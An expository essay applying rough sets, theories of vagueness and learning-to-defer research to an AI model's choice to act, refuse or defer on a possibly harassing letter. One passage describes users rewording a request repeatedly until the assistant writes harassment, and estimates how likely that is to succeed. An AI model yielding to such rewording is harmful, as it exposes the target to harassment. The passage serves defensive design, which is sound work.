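When neighbours are defined by similarity, even Pawlak's boundary can grow as the system observes more features. It cannot grow if neighbours have to be similar on every feature, because a new feature can then only remove neighbours, and the earlier proof still works. A new feature can also only remove neighbours under the two formulas used by Luo and colleagues, since neither a minimum nor a product of probabilities can rise when another probability is included.

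Adding a feature can enlarge the boundary when an overall similarity score determines which requests are neighbours. Suppose two requests are neighbours if they agree on at least 60 percent of their features. One is critical and the other is hostile, but both concern private people, so they agree on one feature out of two and are not neighbours. If both are part of complaints, adding that feature makes them agree on two out of three, and they become neighbours. If one is permissible and the other is not, both are now in the boundary. The distance between two representations is usually an overall score of this kind.

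### Rewording a request

A user might ask for "a letter that makes Keller ashamed" or for "a letter that makes clear to Keller what he has done". If both prompts would lead to the same letter, they should get the same verdict. But the model represents them differently, and it might estimate a probability of 0.88 that the first request is permissible and 0.91 that the second is. If α, the threshold for acting, is 0.9, the assistant defers the first request and acts on the second.

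Users can take advantage of this by rewording a request and trying again. If each new wording had an independent 10 percent chance of getting the assistant to write a harassing letter, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65 percent of the time. The company could have the assistant generate several rewordings of each request and average the estimates, or defer if the versions fall in different regions. It could also keep earlier attempts in the context, so the repetition becomes a feature.

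Ignoring the wording merges granules, which is harmless only if the wording doesn't affect which action is best. Sometimes it does. For example, the second prompt might produce a letter that sets out the unpaid rent without calling Keller a thief, and treating the two prompts alike would then discard a relevant feature. The assistant could instead draft both letters and compare them, since Keller will see only the letter.

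## Whether the boundary captures vagueness in normative concepts

In the record of 40 requests, the reviewers approved seven of the ten hostile messages about public figures, so p = 0.7 for that granule. Two different situations could produce this number. Every reviewer might approve the same seven requests and reject the same three, or seven in ten reviewers might approve each request.

Suppose ten reviewers each judge all ten requests. In both situations, 70 of the 100 judgments are approvals. But two reviewers picked at random always agree about a request in the first situation, and only 53 percent of the time in the second.

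In the first situation, an extra column could split the granule into seven and three, for example if the three rejected messages all mention the target's children. In the second, the reviewers may know everything about each message and still disagree. There might be no column that would separate the requests, because they may not differ in any way that could be recorded.

The company can't tell which situation it is in from a record with one verdict per request, and in the second situation the result of Pawlak's rule depends on how the company reaches that verdict. If a randomly chosen reviewer decides each request, the record has about seven approvals in ten, and the rule defers. If the company records the majority's verdict, all ten requests count as permissible and the granule is unanimous, so the assistant acts on ten requests that three in ten of the company's reviewers would have turned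 down.

Keeping every vote would avoid this. Even then, votes can split for reasons other than vagueness, such as a reviewer being careless or missing a line of the message, so the company should check whether the reviewers still disagree after a second reading.

### Six sources of borderline cases

In *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, Dubois, Esteva and colleagues list six ways a yes-or-no classification can produce a third, middle group. The examples here apply their list to the rule against harassment.

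| Source | Why the case is borderline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual predicate | The word applies more or less, and there is no line | Each further message to Keller is slightly more harassing than the last |
| Uncertain boundary | There is a line, but the person judging doesn't know where | A new reviewer knows that the company limits messages per week but not what the limit is |
| Closeness | The line is known and the case lies near it | The limit is five messages a week and the user asks for the fifth |
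| Disagreement | People draw the line in different places | One reviewer stops at three messages and another at eight |
| Ill-known case | A fact about the case is missing | Nobody knows how many messages Keller has received |
| Too few features | Different cases have the same description | The record has no column for the number of messages |

Rough sets model the last source, whose cause Dubois and colleagues give as a lack of attributes.

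The sources need different responses. The company can add a column for the last source, ask the user about an ill-known case, and look up a limit that a reviewer has forgotten. For gradual predicates and disagreement, there may be nothing to look up. A case that is close to a known line needs no deferral, since its verdict is certain. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a pupil who scores 10 out of 20 on an exam has passed, though less convincingly than one who scores 17.

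Disagreement also produces numbers that look just like probabilities. Suppose three reviewers allow up to three messages a week, five allow up to five, and two allow up to eight. All ten permit the third message and none permits the ninth, so the fourth to the eighth are borderline. If Yᵢ is the set of message counts that reviewer i permits, the counts that everyone permits are the intersection of all the Yᵢ, and each count u has a grade

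μ(u) = the share of reviewers i for whom u ∈ Yᵢ.

The grade is 0.7 for the fourth and fifth messages and 0.2 for the sixth to the eighth. Each reviewer has a sharp rule, and the grade describes only how the rules differ. Dubois and colleagues blame part of the long controversy over vagueness on people who judge a proposal made for one source of vagueness as if it were meant for another. They write that the typical confusion is between degrees of truth, which apply to gradual predicates, and degrees of uncertainty, which apply to unknown or disputed boundaries.

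### "Harmful", "harassing" and "fair"

"Harmful" is a gradual predicate, meaning that it applies in degrees. Dubois and colleagues suggest testing for this by putting "very" in front of the word. "Very harmful" makes sense, but "very single", said of an unmarried person, does not. For many requests, the degree of harm is also uncertain because the harm lies in the future. Whether a letter will wound Keller or merely annoy him depends on things that may be unknown to both the user and the assistant.

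All six sources can apply to "harassing" at once. Harassment is a matter of degree, depending on the number and tone of the messages, reviewers draw the line in different places, users leave out facts, and the record has too few columns. A boundary region built from target and tone mixes these sources, and better features would remove only part of it.

"Fair" fits the list less well. In *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, Venugopal (2026) asks whether a scholarship should go to student A, who has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, or student B, who has 8.7 and severe need. One way to decide is to give grades a weight w and need a weight 1 − w. With invented scores of 0.95 and 0.87 for grades and 0.5 and 1 for need, A scores higher only if w is above about 0.86. The question doesn't specify w. Venugopal argues that a language model asked such a question can't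 give an answer that names a winner, follows from the premises and favours neither student without support.

This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since Venugopal counts any unsupported preference as bias, but it shows why more facts about the two students wouldn't help. For a scholarship, the user could reasonably supply the missing criterion, because they may well sit on the committee. But a user who wants to write to Keller is in a poor position to supply the criterion for harassment.

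Disagreement is the closest of the six sources, but a single committee member can feel torn between merit and need without disagreeing with anyone. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams defends the view that choosing between conflicting values is choosing under indeterminacy, where there is no fact about which option is better.

*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017) describes someone who has to take a bag of goods either to an arts charity or to a charity for the homeless, and uses an observation by Ruth Chang to distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. An extra penny for one option would settle the choice if the two had exactly equal expected value, but it doesn't settle hard conflicts of value. Likewise, raising student A's average from 9.5 to 9.51 would leave most committees as torn as before. A single probability that A is the fair choice doesn't describe this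 well, because even a slight improvement to one option would break a tie between two expected losses.

### Pawlak's claim about vagueness

Pawlak intended the boundary region to represent vagueness as well as to handle missing features. The logician Gottlob Frege wrote in 1893 that a concept without a sharp boundary would correspond to an area without a sharp boundary line, and Pawlak called rough sets a specific implementation of that idea. On his account, a concept is vague if its boundary region contains anything. Vagueness is a property of the set, while uncertainty is a property of individual elements. The rough membership function measures this uncertainty. "Permissible" would then be vague because 30 of the 40 requests are in its boundary, and a particular hostile message about a councillor would be uncertain to degree 0.7.

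The definition classifies some precise concepts as vague. "Sent on a Tuesday" has almost no borderline cases, but if the record contains only target and tone, most granules will include some requests sent on Tuesdays and some sent on other days, so the concept has a large boundary. The definition also excludes some plainly vague concepts. If the record includes the exact time of each request, every request can be alone in its granule, and "harassing" then has no boundary.

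Both problems arise because Pawlak's definitions start from a set X, and every recorded request is either in X or outside it. The reviewers therefore have to give each borderline request a definite verdict before anyone can calculate a lower approximation. Those verdicts remove the vagueness of "permissible" from the data, so the boundary reflects only how coarsely the requests are described.

Some work in the field makes only the narrower claim. *Logic of vague concepts*, which builds a formal logic on rough sets, deals with what it calls epistemological vagueness, caused by incomplete information about the world. This fairly describes the sixth source, but it would be an odd description of a message that the reviewers have read in full, with its whole history, and still disagree about.

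Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński, in *Distinguishing Vagueness from Ambiguity in Rough Set Approximations*, propose a repair. They quote a remark by Dubois and Prade that "indiscernibility and vagueness are distinct facets of imperfect knowledge", and they represent the two separately. A concept gets a pair of sets, X for the cases that surely belong to it and Y for those that surely do not. The two don't overlap and needn't cover everything. The method then takes the lower approximation of each. The undecided cases are

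U − (lower(X) ∪ lower(Y)),

and they consist of the cases in neither X nor Y, which are vague, and the cases in X or Y that the features fail to separate from others.

Suppose the reviewers may answer "clearly permissible", "borderline" or "clearly not permissible". Four granules of ten requests might then look like this.

| Clearly permissible | Borderline | Clearly not permissible | Decision | Reason for deferring |
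|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Act | |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | Defer | The features are too coarse |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Defer | The concept is vague |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | Defer | Three requests are vague, and the features do not separate the other seven from them |

The second and third rows separate the two readings of 0.7 given at the start. Keeping them separate makes the record harder to collect, because reviewers must be willing to mark a case as borderline, and those who are paid to clear a queue may not do so often.

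Greco and colleagues also adapt the method to ordered features. If one student has better marks than another in every subject but is placed in a worse class, the adapted method treats both assignments as doubtful. For harassment, suppose the reviewers turned down a fourth message in a week and approved a fifth that was otherwise the same. Under Pawlak's rule there is no conflict, because the two requests have different descriptions. The ordered version defers both. It can therefore detect some of the inconsistency that a gradual predicate produces when neighbouring cases are so alike that reviewers draw the line in a slightly different place each time.

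### The sharp edge of the boundary

Even if the boundary region held all the borderline cases and no others, its own edges would be sharp. In the panel of ten reviewers, the third message in a week is clearly permissible and the fourth is borderline. Few people would accept that the clear cases end exactly there, and an eleventh reviewer who stops at two messages would move the edge. Philosophers call the lack of a sharp line between a vague concept's clear and borderline cases *higher-order vagueness*. *Higher order vagueness and rough sets* (2013) describes the objection that Pawlak's approach seems implausible as an account of vagueness because the region it constructs must be precise.

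Skowron and Swiniarski (2005), in *Rough Sets and Higher Order Vagueness*, concede that Pawlak's lower approximation, upper approximation and boundary are all sharp sets, but reply that nobody should look at the regions of a single table. A system has to extend its regions to unseen cases by weighing arguments for and against including each one. It then tests the extended regions on new information and revises both the regions and the method that produced them. The concept may drift in the meantime. They conclude that the regions of a vague concept are not sharp because they are always temporary.

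The description of learning is accurate, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. Suppose the company relearns its regions every month. On any given day there is still a last message that counts as clearly permissible, and redrawing a sharp line every month doesn't make it vague. The company could count how many months a request fell in the positive region, and trust a request that was there for all twelve more than one that was there for seven. That would be useful, but "in the positive region all year" is another sharp category, so the same problem recurs at a higher level.

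This matters less for an assistant than for a theory of vagueness. Every request gets one of three actions, so there has to be a line somewhere, but the designer can control how much depends on its exact position. When α comes from the losses, acting and deferring have almost the same expected loss for a request near α. With the figures from the Keller example, α is 0.9, and deferring a request that has a 0.89 probability of being permissible lowers the expected loss by only 0.1 compared with acting on it. Under Pawlak's rule, the difference can be much larger. If 99 requests in 100 are permissible, the rule defers at a loss of 1, when acting would have an expected loss of 0.1.

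### If there is a hidden line

Philosophers disagree about what a borderline case is, and their answers bear on the choice to act, refuse or defer. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of *epistemicism*, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On his view, there is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. Someone who guessed it correctly still wouldn't know it, because the boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word, and a slight change in usage would have moved it.

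Epistemicism fits the decision-theoretic rough set. If a hidden line separates permissible messages from the rest, "the probability that this message is permissible" makes sense even when every other fact is known. The assistant can therefore use 0.7 in the formulas, and the lowest expected loss again comes from deferring.

It is much harder to say where the 0.7 would come from. If nobody can know where the line is, ten reviewers' votes are weak evidence about which side of it a message falls on. The share of reviewers who approve measures how people use the word, which may not equal the chance of being right. Epistemicism also weakens one reason for deferring, since the moderator who receives the case can't know where the line is either.

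Williams treats doubt about the facts differently from doubt about which moral standard is correct. Suppose one option has a value of 1 if a vague condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent thinks each equally likely. Another option has a guaranteed value of 0.8. If the agent is unsure about the facts, the first option has an expected value of 0.5, so the second is better. But if the agent is unsure which moral standard is correct, Williams would leave that doubt out of the calculation, so the first option is worth either 1 or 0 and the agent can't tell which. The expected-loss table depends on treating doubts about borderline cases as factual. Given epistemicism, Williams leans towards treating them that way, but knows of no compelling argument for it.

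### If there are several admissible lines

*Supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, has no hidden line. A vague word has many *precisifications*, each an admissible way of drawing a sharp line for it. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate. This suggests an obvious rule for the assistant:

- act if the request is permissible on every precisification;
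- refuse if it is permissible on none;
- otherwise defer.

The rule resembles Pawlak's, but it applies many lines to a single case, while Pawlak's applies one line to many cases that share a description. It can therefore defer a message even when the assistant knows everything about it, and Pawlak's boundary may miss such a message.

Checking every precisification also handles lists of vague words well, as do regions formed directly for "permissible". If the policy forbids threats and insults, and a message is one or the other on every precisification, the assistant can refuse without settling which.

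The third line of the rule needs more support than supervaluationism gives it, because a theory of truth doesn't cover how to act when a statement is indeterminate. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) develops a decision theory for such cases, using an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Somebody named Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can give up a final party now for an investment that will make Omega rich.

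| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine left Alpha with an ordinary 50 percent chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting would have −40, so Alpha should invest. When survival is indeterminate, there are no chances to average over. Williams considers a rule called Caprice, which permits any action that is best on at least one precisification, so here it permits both. A stricter rule, Randomize, requires Alpha to choose at random, giving each action a probability equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best.

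Surprisingly, Caprice rules out deferring on the message to Keller if the message is borderline and the assistant knows every fact about it. With the same losses as before, writing the message is best on the precisifications that permit it, and refusing is best on those that forbid it. Deferring has a loss of 1 on all of them and is never best. Yet deferring would be the right choice if 0.7 were an ordinary probability, so the same losses can require different actions depending on how that number is interpreted.

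The difference depends on whether the assistant may mix precisifications. If it could give weight 0.7 to one group and 0.3 to the other, deferring would be best under that weighting. Williams excludes such mixtures and says that requiring them would be ad hoc when the uncertainty comes from indeterminacy. Someone who thinks caution is the natural response to a borderline case will see this as a reason to doubt Caprice.

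A more practical drawback of Randomize is that two users who send the same message on the same day could get different answers for no reason anybody could give them. An agent who chooses afresh each time can also lose money. Alpha might invest today on the view that Omega is Alpha, then sell the contract tomorrow for next to nothing on the opposite view, which would leave Alpha worse off on every precisification.

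Williams argues that an agent who faces an indeterminate choice should make up its mind and stick to the decision in later cases. A company would pick one admissible limit, say five messages a week, and apply it from then on. Once it had decided the first such case, later ones would no longer go to the moderators. The limit would be arbitrary, and Williams accepts that such choices should leave people uneasy, because the process behind them could as easily have produced the opposite answer.

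*Indeterminate Oughts* also contains a better argument for deferring. Someone has promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the fork is not definitely wrong, but a good agent brings the spoon, because only the spoon is a reliable way to keep the promise. If asking the user a question is definitely permissible and writing the letter is not definitely permissible, the same reasoning favours the question. The argument uses no probabilities. But it does not count the small loss from asking as a wrong, and if nobody is entitled to the assistant's help, refusing is definitely permissible too. An assistant that reasoned this way would need another reason to prefer a question to a refusal, such as the honest creditor's loss of 4.

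### If permissibility comes in degrees

Degree theories treat "this message is permissible" as partly true in borderline cases. Williams shows that the choice between theories can matter a great deal when someone has to count such cases. In his example, a bower bird values an outcome by the number of objects for which "this is blue" is true, and it can create either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones.

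| Theory of borderline cases | Value of two borderline blue objects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false that they are blue | 0 | One clearly blue object |
| Both true and false that they are blue | 2 | Two borderline objects |
| True to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | One clearly blue object |
| True to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | Two borderline objects |

A company that reported how many harassing letters its assistant had written would face the same choice. A thousand borderline letters could count as none, as a thousand, or as something in between.

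If writing a fully harassing letter has a loss of 10, and the loss scales with the degree of harassment, then writing a letter that is harassing to degree 0.3 has a loss of 3. A 30 percent chance that a letter is fully harassing has the same expected loss. Over 100 letters, the partly harassing ones cause 100 people a loss of 3 each, while the uncertain ones cause about 30 people a loss of 10 each. The expected totals are equal, but a company that worries most about serious cases shouldn't be indifferent between the two.

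Asking a question also affects the two numbers differently. Suppose a message is harassing to degree 0.1 if it is the first and 0.9 if it is the eighth, and the assistant thinks these equally likely. Writing it at once has an expected loss of 5, and refusing at once has an expected loss of 2. If the assistant asks first, it writes the first message, for a loss of 1, or refuses the eighth, for a loss of 0.4. Asking itself adds a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 1.7, and the question is worthwhile. But 0.7 of that loss remains even when the assistant knows which message it is, because the message is somewhat harassing in either case.

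Degrees are hard to combine. In fuzzy set theory, the best-known degree theory in computer science, the degree of "A or B" is usually defined as the higher of the degrees of A and B. In the earlier granule, six of ten requests were harassing and the other four were defamatory. Treating these shares as degrees gives "harassing or defamatory" a degree of 0.6, although all ten requests broke the rule. Pawlak points out that rough membership in "A or B" can't generally be calculated from the separate memberships in A and B, and the same is true of probability.

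Choosing the action that is permissible to the highest degree, as Williams suggests degree theorists should, is also not enough. Williams notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, choosing the action most likely to be right, is known to fail. A doctor may do best to prescribe a drug that is certainly not the ideal one if each of the alternatives might kill the patient. Deferring is similar, since it is never ideal in hindsight and is justified only because it avoids larger losses.

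### Whether moral words are special

"Bald" and "heap" are the usual examples of vague words, and their vagueness worries few people. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that moral words behave differently. In the paper's example, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for some durations in between.

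To test whether moral vagueness could be only vagueness in language, Schoenfield imagines a couple agonising over whether a late abortion would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and they learn from the data that usage settles the matter. Schoenfield finds it absurd that this could resolve their moral question, at least for a *robust moral realist*, who believes that moral facts are part of the world and don't depend on how people think or talk. The same point counts against Williamson's epistemicism, according to which we don't know where the line is because its position is sensitive to usage. Schoenfield concludes that, if robust realism is true, moral vagueness lies in the moral facts themselves.

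A system trained on reviewers' verdicts, much like the anthropologist, has excellent data on how people apply a word. Those data are surely relevant to "harassing" as a term in a company's policy, because the company chose the word, and what its reviewers and users take it to cover helps determine what the policy forbids. The data are much weaker evidence on whether it would be wrong to humiliate Keller. A survey could still count as testimony if many thoughtful people had considered that question, but Schoenfield notes that philosophers dispute how much weight moral testimony deserves. A designer should therefore decide whether "permissible" means allowed by the policy or morally permissible before treating the share of reviewers who approve an action as the probability that it is permissible.

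Schoenfield's conclusion depends on robust realism and on ruling out the alternatives, which others have defended. Sud argues that a realist can treat moral vagueness as purely linguistic by holding that the role of moral words in practical reasoning fixes what they refer to. Wen offers an account, compatible with a minimal form of realism, on which the reference of moral words does shift. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the epistemicist view against several recent arguments. The dispute matters little for the policy reading of "permissible", but for the moral reading it affects whether there is anything to assign a probability to.

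### Open texture

Some requests are unclear because nobody thought of them when writing the rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of rules. In his example, a rule forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers a car, but its authors may never have considered roller skates or a toy car, so they may not have decided whether to forbid them. Hart held that the officials who apply the rule then have to make that choice.

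A user might ask the assistant to build a public web page that counts the days since Keller last paid rent. The page contains no insult and sends Keller no message. A rule about harassing messages may not clearly apply to it, and the reviewers' table has no row for it. Pawlak's boundary leaves out requests without precedents, and the version with two separate evaluations defers them only if their features show that they are new. If the record describes the page as private and critical, the request is grouped with ten old requests that it hardly resembles.

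Ronald Dworkin objected that judges in hard cases are not free to choose, because the principles behind the law still support one answer. If he is right, some of the reviewers who disagree about the web page are mistaken, and the share of approvals again measures uncertainty about a fact. The expected-loss calculation would then be easier to defend but no easier to carry out, because the reviewers disagree about the principles that are supposed to settle the question.

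Lon Fuller raised a different difficulty, which affects the clear cases. A group of veterans wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from certain that the rule against vehicles should keep it out, and only the rule's purpose can show why. An assistant will get similar requests. For instance, someone who trains housing officers may ask for a realistic example of a harassing message to a tenant. The text would be harassing on every precisification, and all the reviewers might say so. A system that had learned only how people use the word would refuse with confidence, so its boundary would not reflect the doubt about whether the rule applies.

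## When handing a case to a person improves the decision

Whether deferring is the right decision depends on what happens to the request afterwards, which the fixed loss of 1 used so far does not reflect. A moderator who receives the message to Keller may take a week to answer, know less than the assistant, or approve harassment by mistake.

### Sequential three-way decisions

Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, treats an undecided case as one that needs a more detailed description. The designer arranges the possible descriptions in levels, from n, the coarsest, down to 0, the finest. Each level i has its own evaluation vᵢ. Every level above 0 also has two thresholds, αᵢ and βᵢ, while level 0 has a single threshold, γ₀. The algorithm works as follows:

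1. Start at level n with all the cases.
2. Describe each case at the current level and calculate its value vᵢ.
3. Accept the case if the value is at least αᵢ, reject it if the value is at most βᵢ, and otherwise keep it.
4. Take the remaining cases down one level. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cases remain or level 0 is next.
5. At level 0, accept each remaining case whose value is at least γ₀ and reject the others.

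For the 40 requests, the company could start by checking the target and tone, then ask the tribunal whether a complaint exists, and finally have a moderator read the user's whole history with the target. Suppose these three levels cost 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5 per request, and the moderator makes no errors. The first two levels use the thresholds from the Keller losses, except that the last row of the table lowers β to 0.05 at the first level.

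| Procedure | Complaint checks | Full reviews | Cost of the process | Honest users refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator reads everything | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sequential, first β = 0.25 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Sequential, first β = 0.05 | 30 | 12 | 15.5 | 0 | 15.5 |

Yao notes that designers typically use a larger α and a smaller β at the coarser levels. The last row shows why: an early refusal is final, but an undecided request gets another look. The sequential method saves money only if it settles enough requests early. If all 40 requests went through all three steps, it would cost 32, more than sending everything straight to a moderator.

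Yao assumes that each case either meets the conditions or doesn't, even if no one can find out which. A borderline message may not fit this assumption. More detail may never show whether it is harassment, but level 0 leaves only two options, so the message still gets a verdict.

### Wald's sequential test

Yao finds the basic idea in Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, an early account of the method that arose from the Navy's ammunition problem. In a companion article, Wald (1945), *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator sets the acceptable risk of each wrong choice beforehand.

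Suppose the assistant can read the user's earlier messages to Keller one at a time. Let a be the acceptable chance of refusing an honest creditor and b the acceptable chance of writing for a harasser. The *likelihood ratio* L is the probability of the observed messages if the user is a harasser, divided by their probability if the user is an honest creditor. Wald's test then says:

- refuse if L ≥ (1 − b)/a;
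- write the letter if L ≤ b/(1 − a);
- otherwise read another message.

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the two limits are 9.5 and about 0.056. Suppose 80 percent of a harasser's messages are hostile, compared with 40 percent of an honest creditor's, and that the messages are independent. Each hostile message then doubles L, and each calm one divides it by three. If L starts at 1, four hostile messages in a row raise it to 16, so the assistant refuses. If the first three messages are calm instead, L falls to 1/27, so the assistant writes the letter.

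The likelihood ratio also updates the probabilities used earlier. If the request is permissible exactly when the user is an honest creditor, and the chance of that started at 70 percent, four hostile messages would lower it to about 13 percent, below the 0.25 threshold. Three calm messages would instead raise it to about 98 percent, above the 0.9 threshold.

Wald's tester can always make another observation of the same kind, but a user's history with Keller may contain only two messages. Once the assistant has read them, it has to settle for a two-way decision or find somebody who knows more.

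### Adding the reviewer's errors

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, propose *learning to defer*, which trains a system to hand over the cases on which a person is likely to do better. They replace the older method's fixed penalty for deferring with the loss from the person's decision, and prove that the older method is the special case in which this loss is constant.

For the message to Keller, let c be the cost of a review and e the probability that the reviewer gives the wrong verdict, in either direction. A wrong verdict has a loss of 4 if the request is permissible and 10 if it is not, so

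R(defer) = c + e(4p + 10(1 − p)).

With p = 0.7 and c = 0.5, deferring has an expected loss of 0.5 + 5.8e, compared with 2.8 for refusing and 3 for acting. Deferring is therefore best only when the reviewer's error rate e is below 2.3/5.8, or about 0.40. The earlier fixed loss of 1 for deferring corresponds to a reviewer who errs on about 9 percent of such requests.

The reviewer's error rate also moves both thresholds:

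| Reviewer's error rate | Refuse if p is at most | Act if p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

If the reviewer's error rate is above about 41 percent, deferring is never the best action. When the loss from deferring was fixed, the assistant deferred more but never refused more as the company became more worried about harassment. With a fallible reviewer, it may also refuse more. Suppose the reviewer errs 15 percent of the time and the company raises the loss from helping a harasser from 10 to 50. At p = 0.7, the expected loss from deferring rises from 1.37 to 3.17, because the reviewer might approve a harasser's letter, while the expected loss from refusing stays at 2.8. The assistant should therefore refuse.

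Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive a simpler rule for when all errors are equally bad and expert review is free. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the system's own best answer. They also train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that a limited model can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. In one image experiment, a simulated expert identified five of ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12 percent accuracy, while a method that trained two models separately and compared their confidence reached 62.33 percent.

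Newer work extends the same calculation to several experts. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert's known fee is added to the loss from a wrong prediction, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest expected total. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) uses the same sum for predicting numbers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) rescales the total so that it is 1 when the expert is wrong but still above 0 when the expert is correct, because of the fee.

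Choosing among experts requires knowing how likely each one is to be right on the input at hand, not just an overall error rate. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates this probability separately for each expert. Suppose a junior moderator costs 0.5 and errs on 20 percent of requests like Keller's, while a senior one costs 1.2 and errs on 2 percent. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 1.66 with the junior moderator and about 1.32 with the senior one, so the assistant should choose the senior moderator despite the higher fee.

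A person can also supply information instead of a verdict. A moderator might tell the assistant that Keller has blocked the user's number and leave the decision to the assistant. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) criticises earlier work for limiting human feedback to the expert's prediction and for ignoring the budget for requesting feedback.

### Which cases to hand over

The most uncertain cases are not always worth deferring. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

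The same can happen with the 40 requests. Suppose moderators are good at judging hostile messages about public figures, but when a message is about a private person, they see only its text, so they often can't tell whether a complaint exists.

| Granule | p | Lowest loss without review | Reviewer's error rate | Loss from deferring | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, hostile | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 0.79 | Defer |
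| Private, critical | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.60 | Refuse |
| Private, hostile | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | Refuse |

The requests in the evenly split granule are the most uncertain, but the assistant should refuse them without a review. In the last row, the loss from a review is greater than the loss from the errors it would prevent, even if the reviewer is perfect.

A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve the decisions. In an experiment on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker with extra information but reversed 30 percent of its predictions for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate than the model overall. The system that learned to defer passed it more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones'. The best version of this system was more accurate than either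 the decision-maker or an ordinary classifier alone.

An accurate reviewer does not guarantee a fair system. Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets, using 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system deferred by comparing the classifier's confidence with the expert's, the gap grew to 0.449. A company therefore has to measure fairness in the final verdicts, after moderators have reviewed the deferred cases.

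### Can people tell apart cases that look the same?

The reviewer error rates used so far are invented. A company also needs to know whether its reviewers add anything that an algorithm could not get from the recorded features. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to emergency doctors' decisions about patients with bleeding in the digestive tract.

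The doctors decided whether to admit each patient to hospital. A standard risk score uses nine features, such as pulse and blood pressure. The data covered 3,617 patients and recorded whether each later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or was readmitted within 30 days of being sent home.

The test pairs patients who match on all nine features and swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair with probability one half. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the nine features, the swapped decisions should do about as well as the real ones.

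Of 1,000 identical pairs, a swap would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in two. The chance of the doctors doing this well by luck was below 0.001. The doctors therefore knew something that no algorithm limited to those nine features could use. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out. But in the other 956 pairs, a swap would have made no difference to the number of errors.

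The doctors did this although they were less accurate overall. They judged 55 percent of patients correctly, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 judged 79 percent correctly. The doctors admitted 86 percent of patients and missed very few who needed care, so their lower accuracy partly reflects caution.

Exact matching works poorly when most patients are almost unique. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use larger groups. Let X be the recorded features, Y the outcome and F a class of algorithms. A group S is *indistinguishable* to F if, for every algorithm f in F,

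|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. In words, none of the algorithms' predictions has more than a weak linear relation to the outcome within the group. Every granule meets this condition, because each algorithm gives all its cases the same prediction. A larger group can meet it too, so the definition generalises Pawlak's granules.

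One study compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 patients, so they could not separate the sick from the healthy in that group. The radiologists' verdicts on those patients correlated with the correct answer, although the radiologists saw only the same X-rays as the algorithms.

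Whether to defer those 148 cases depends on the losses. The published rates fit a group of 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it. The first radiologist cleared 18 of the healthy patients but missed 17 of the sick ones. The second cleared 20 and missed 29. If missing a collapsed lung is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital should not let either radiologist overrule the algorithms in this group. It could still use their opinions as one more feature.

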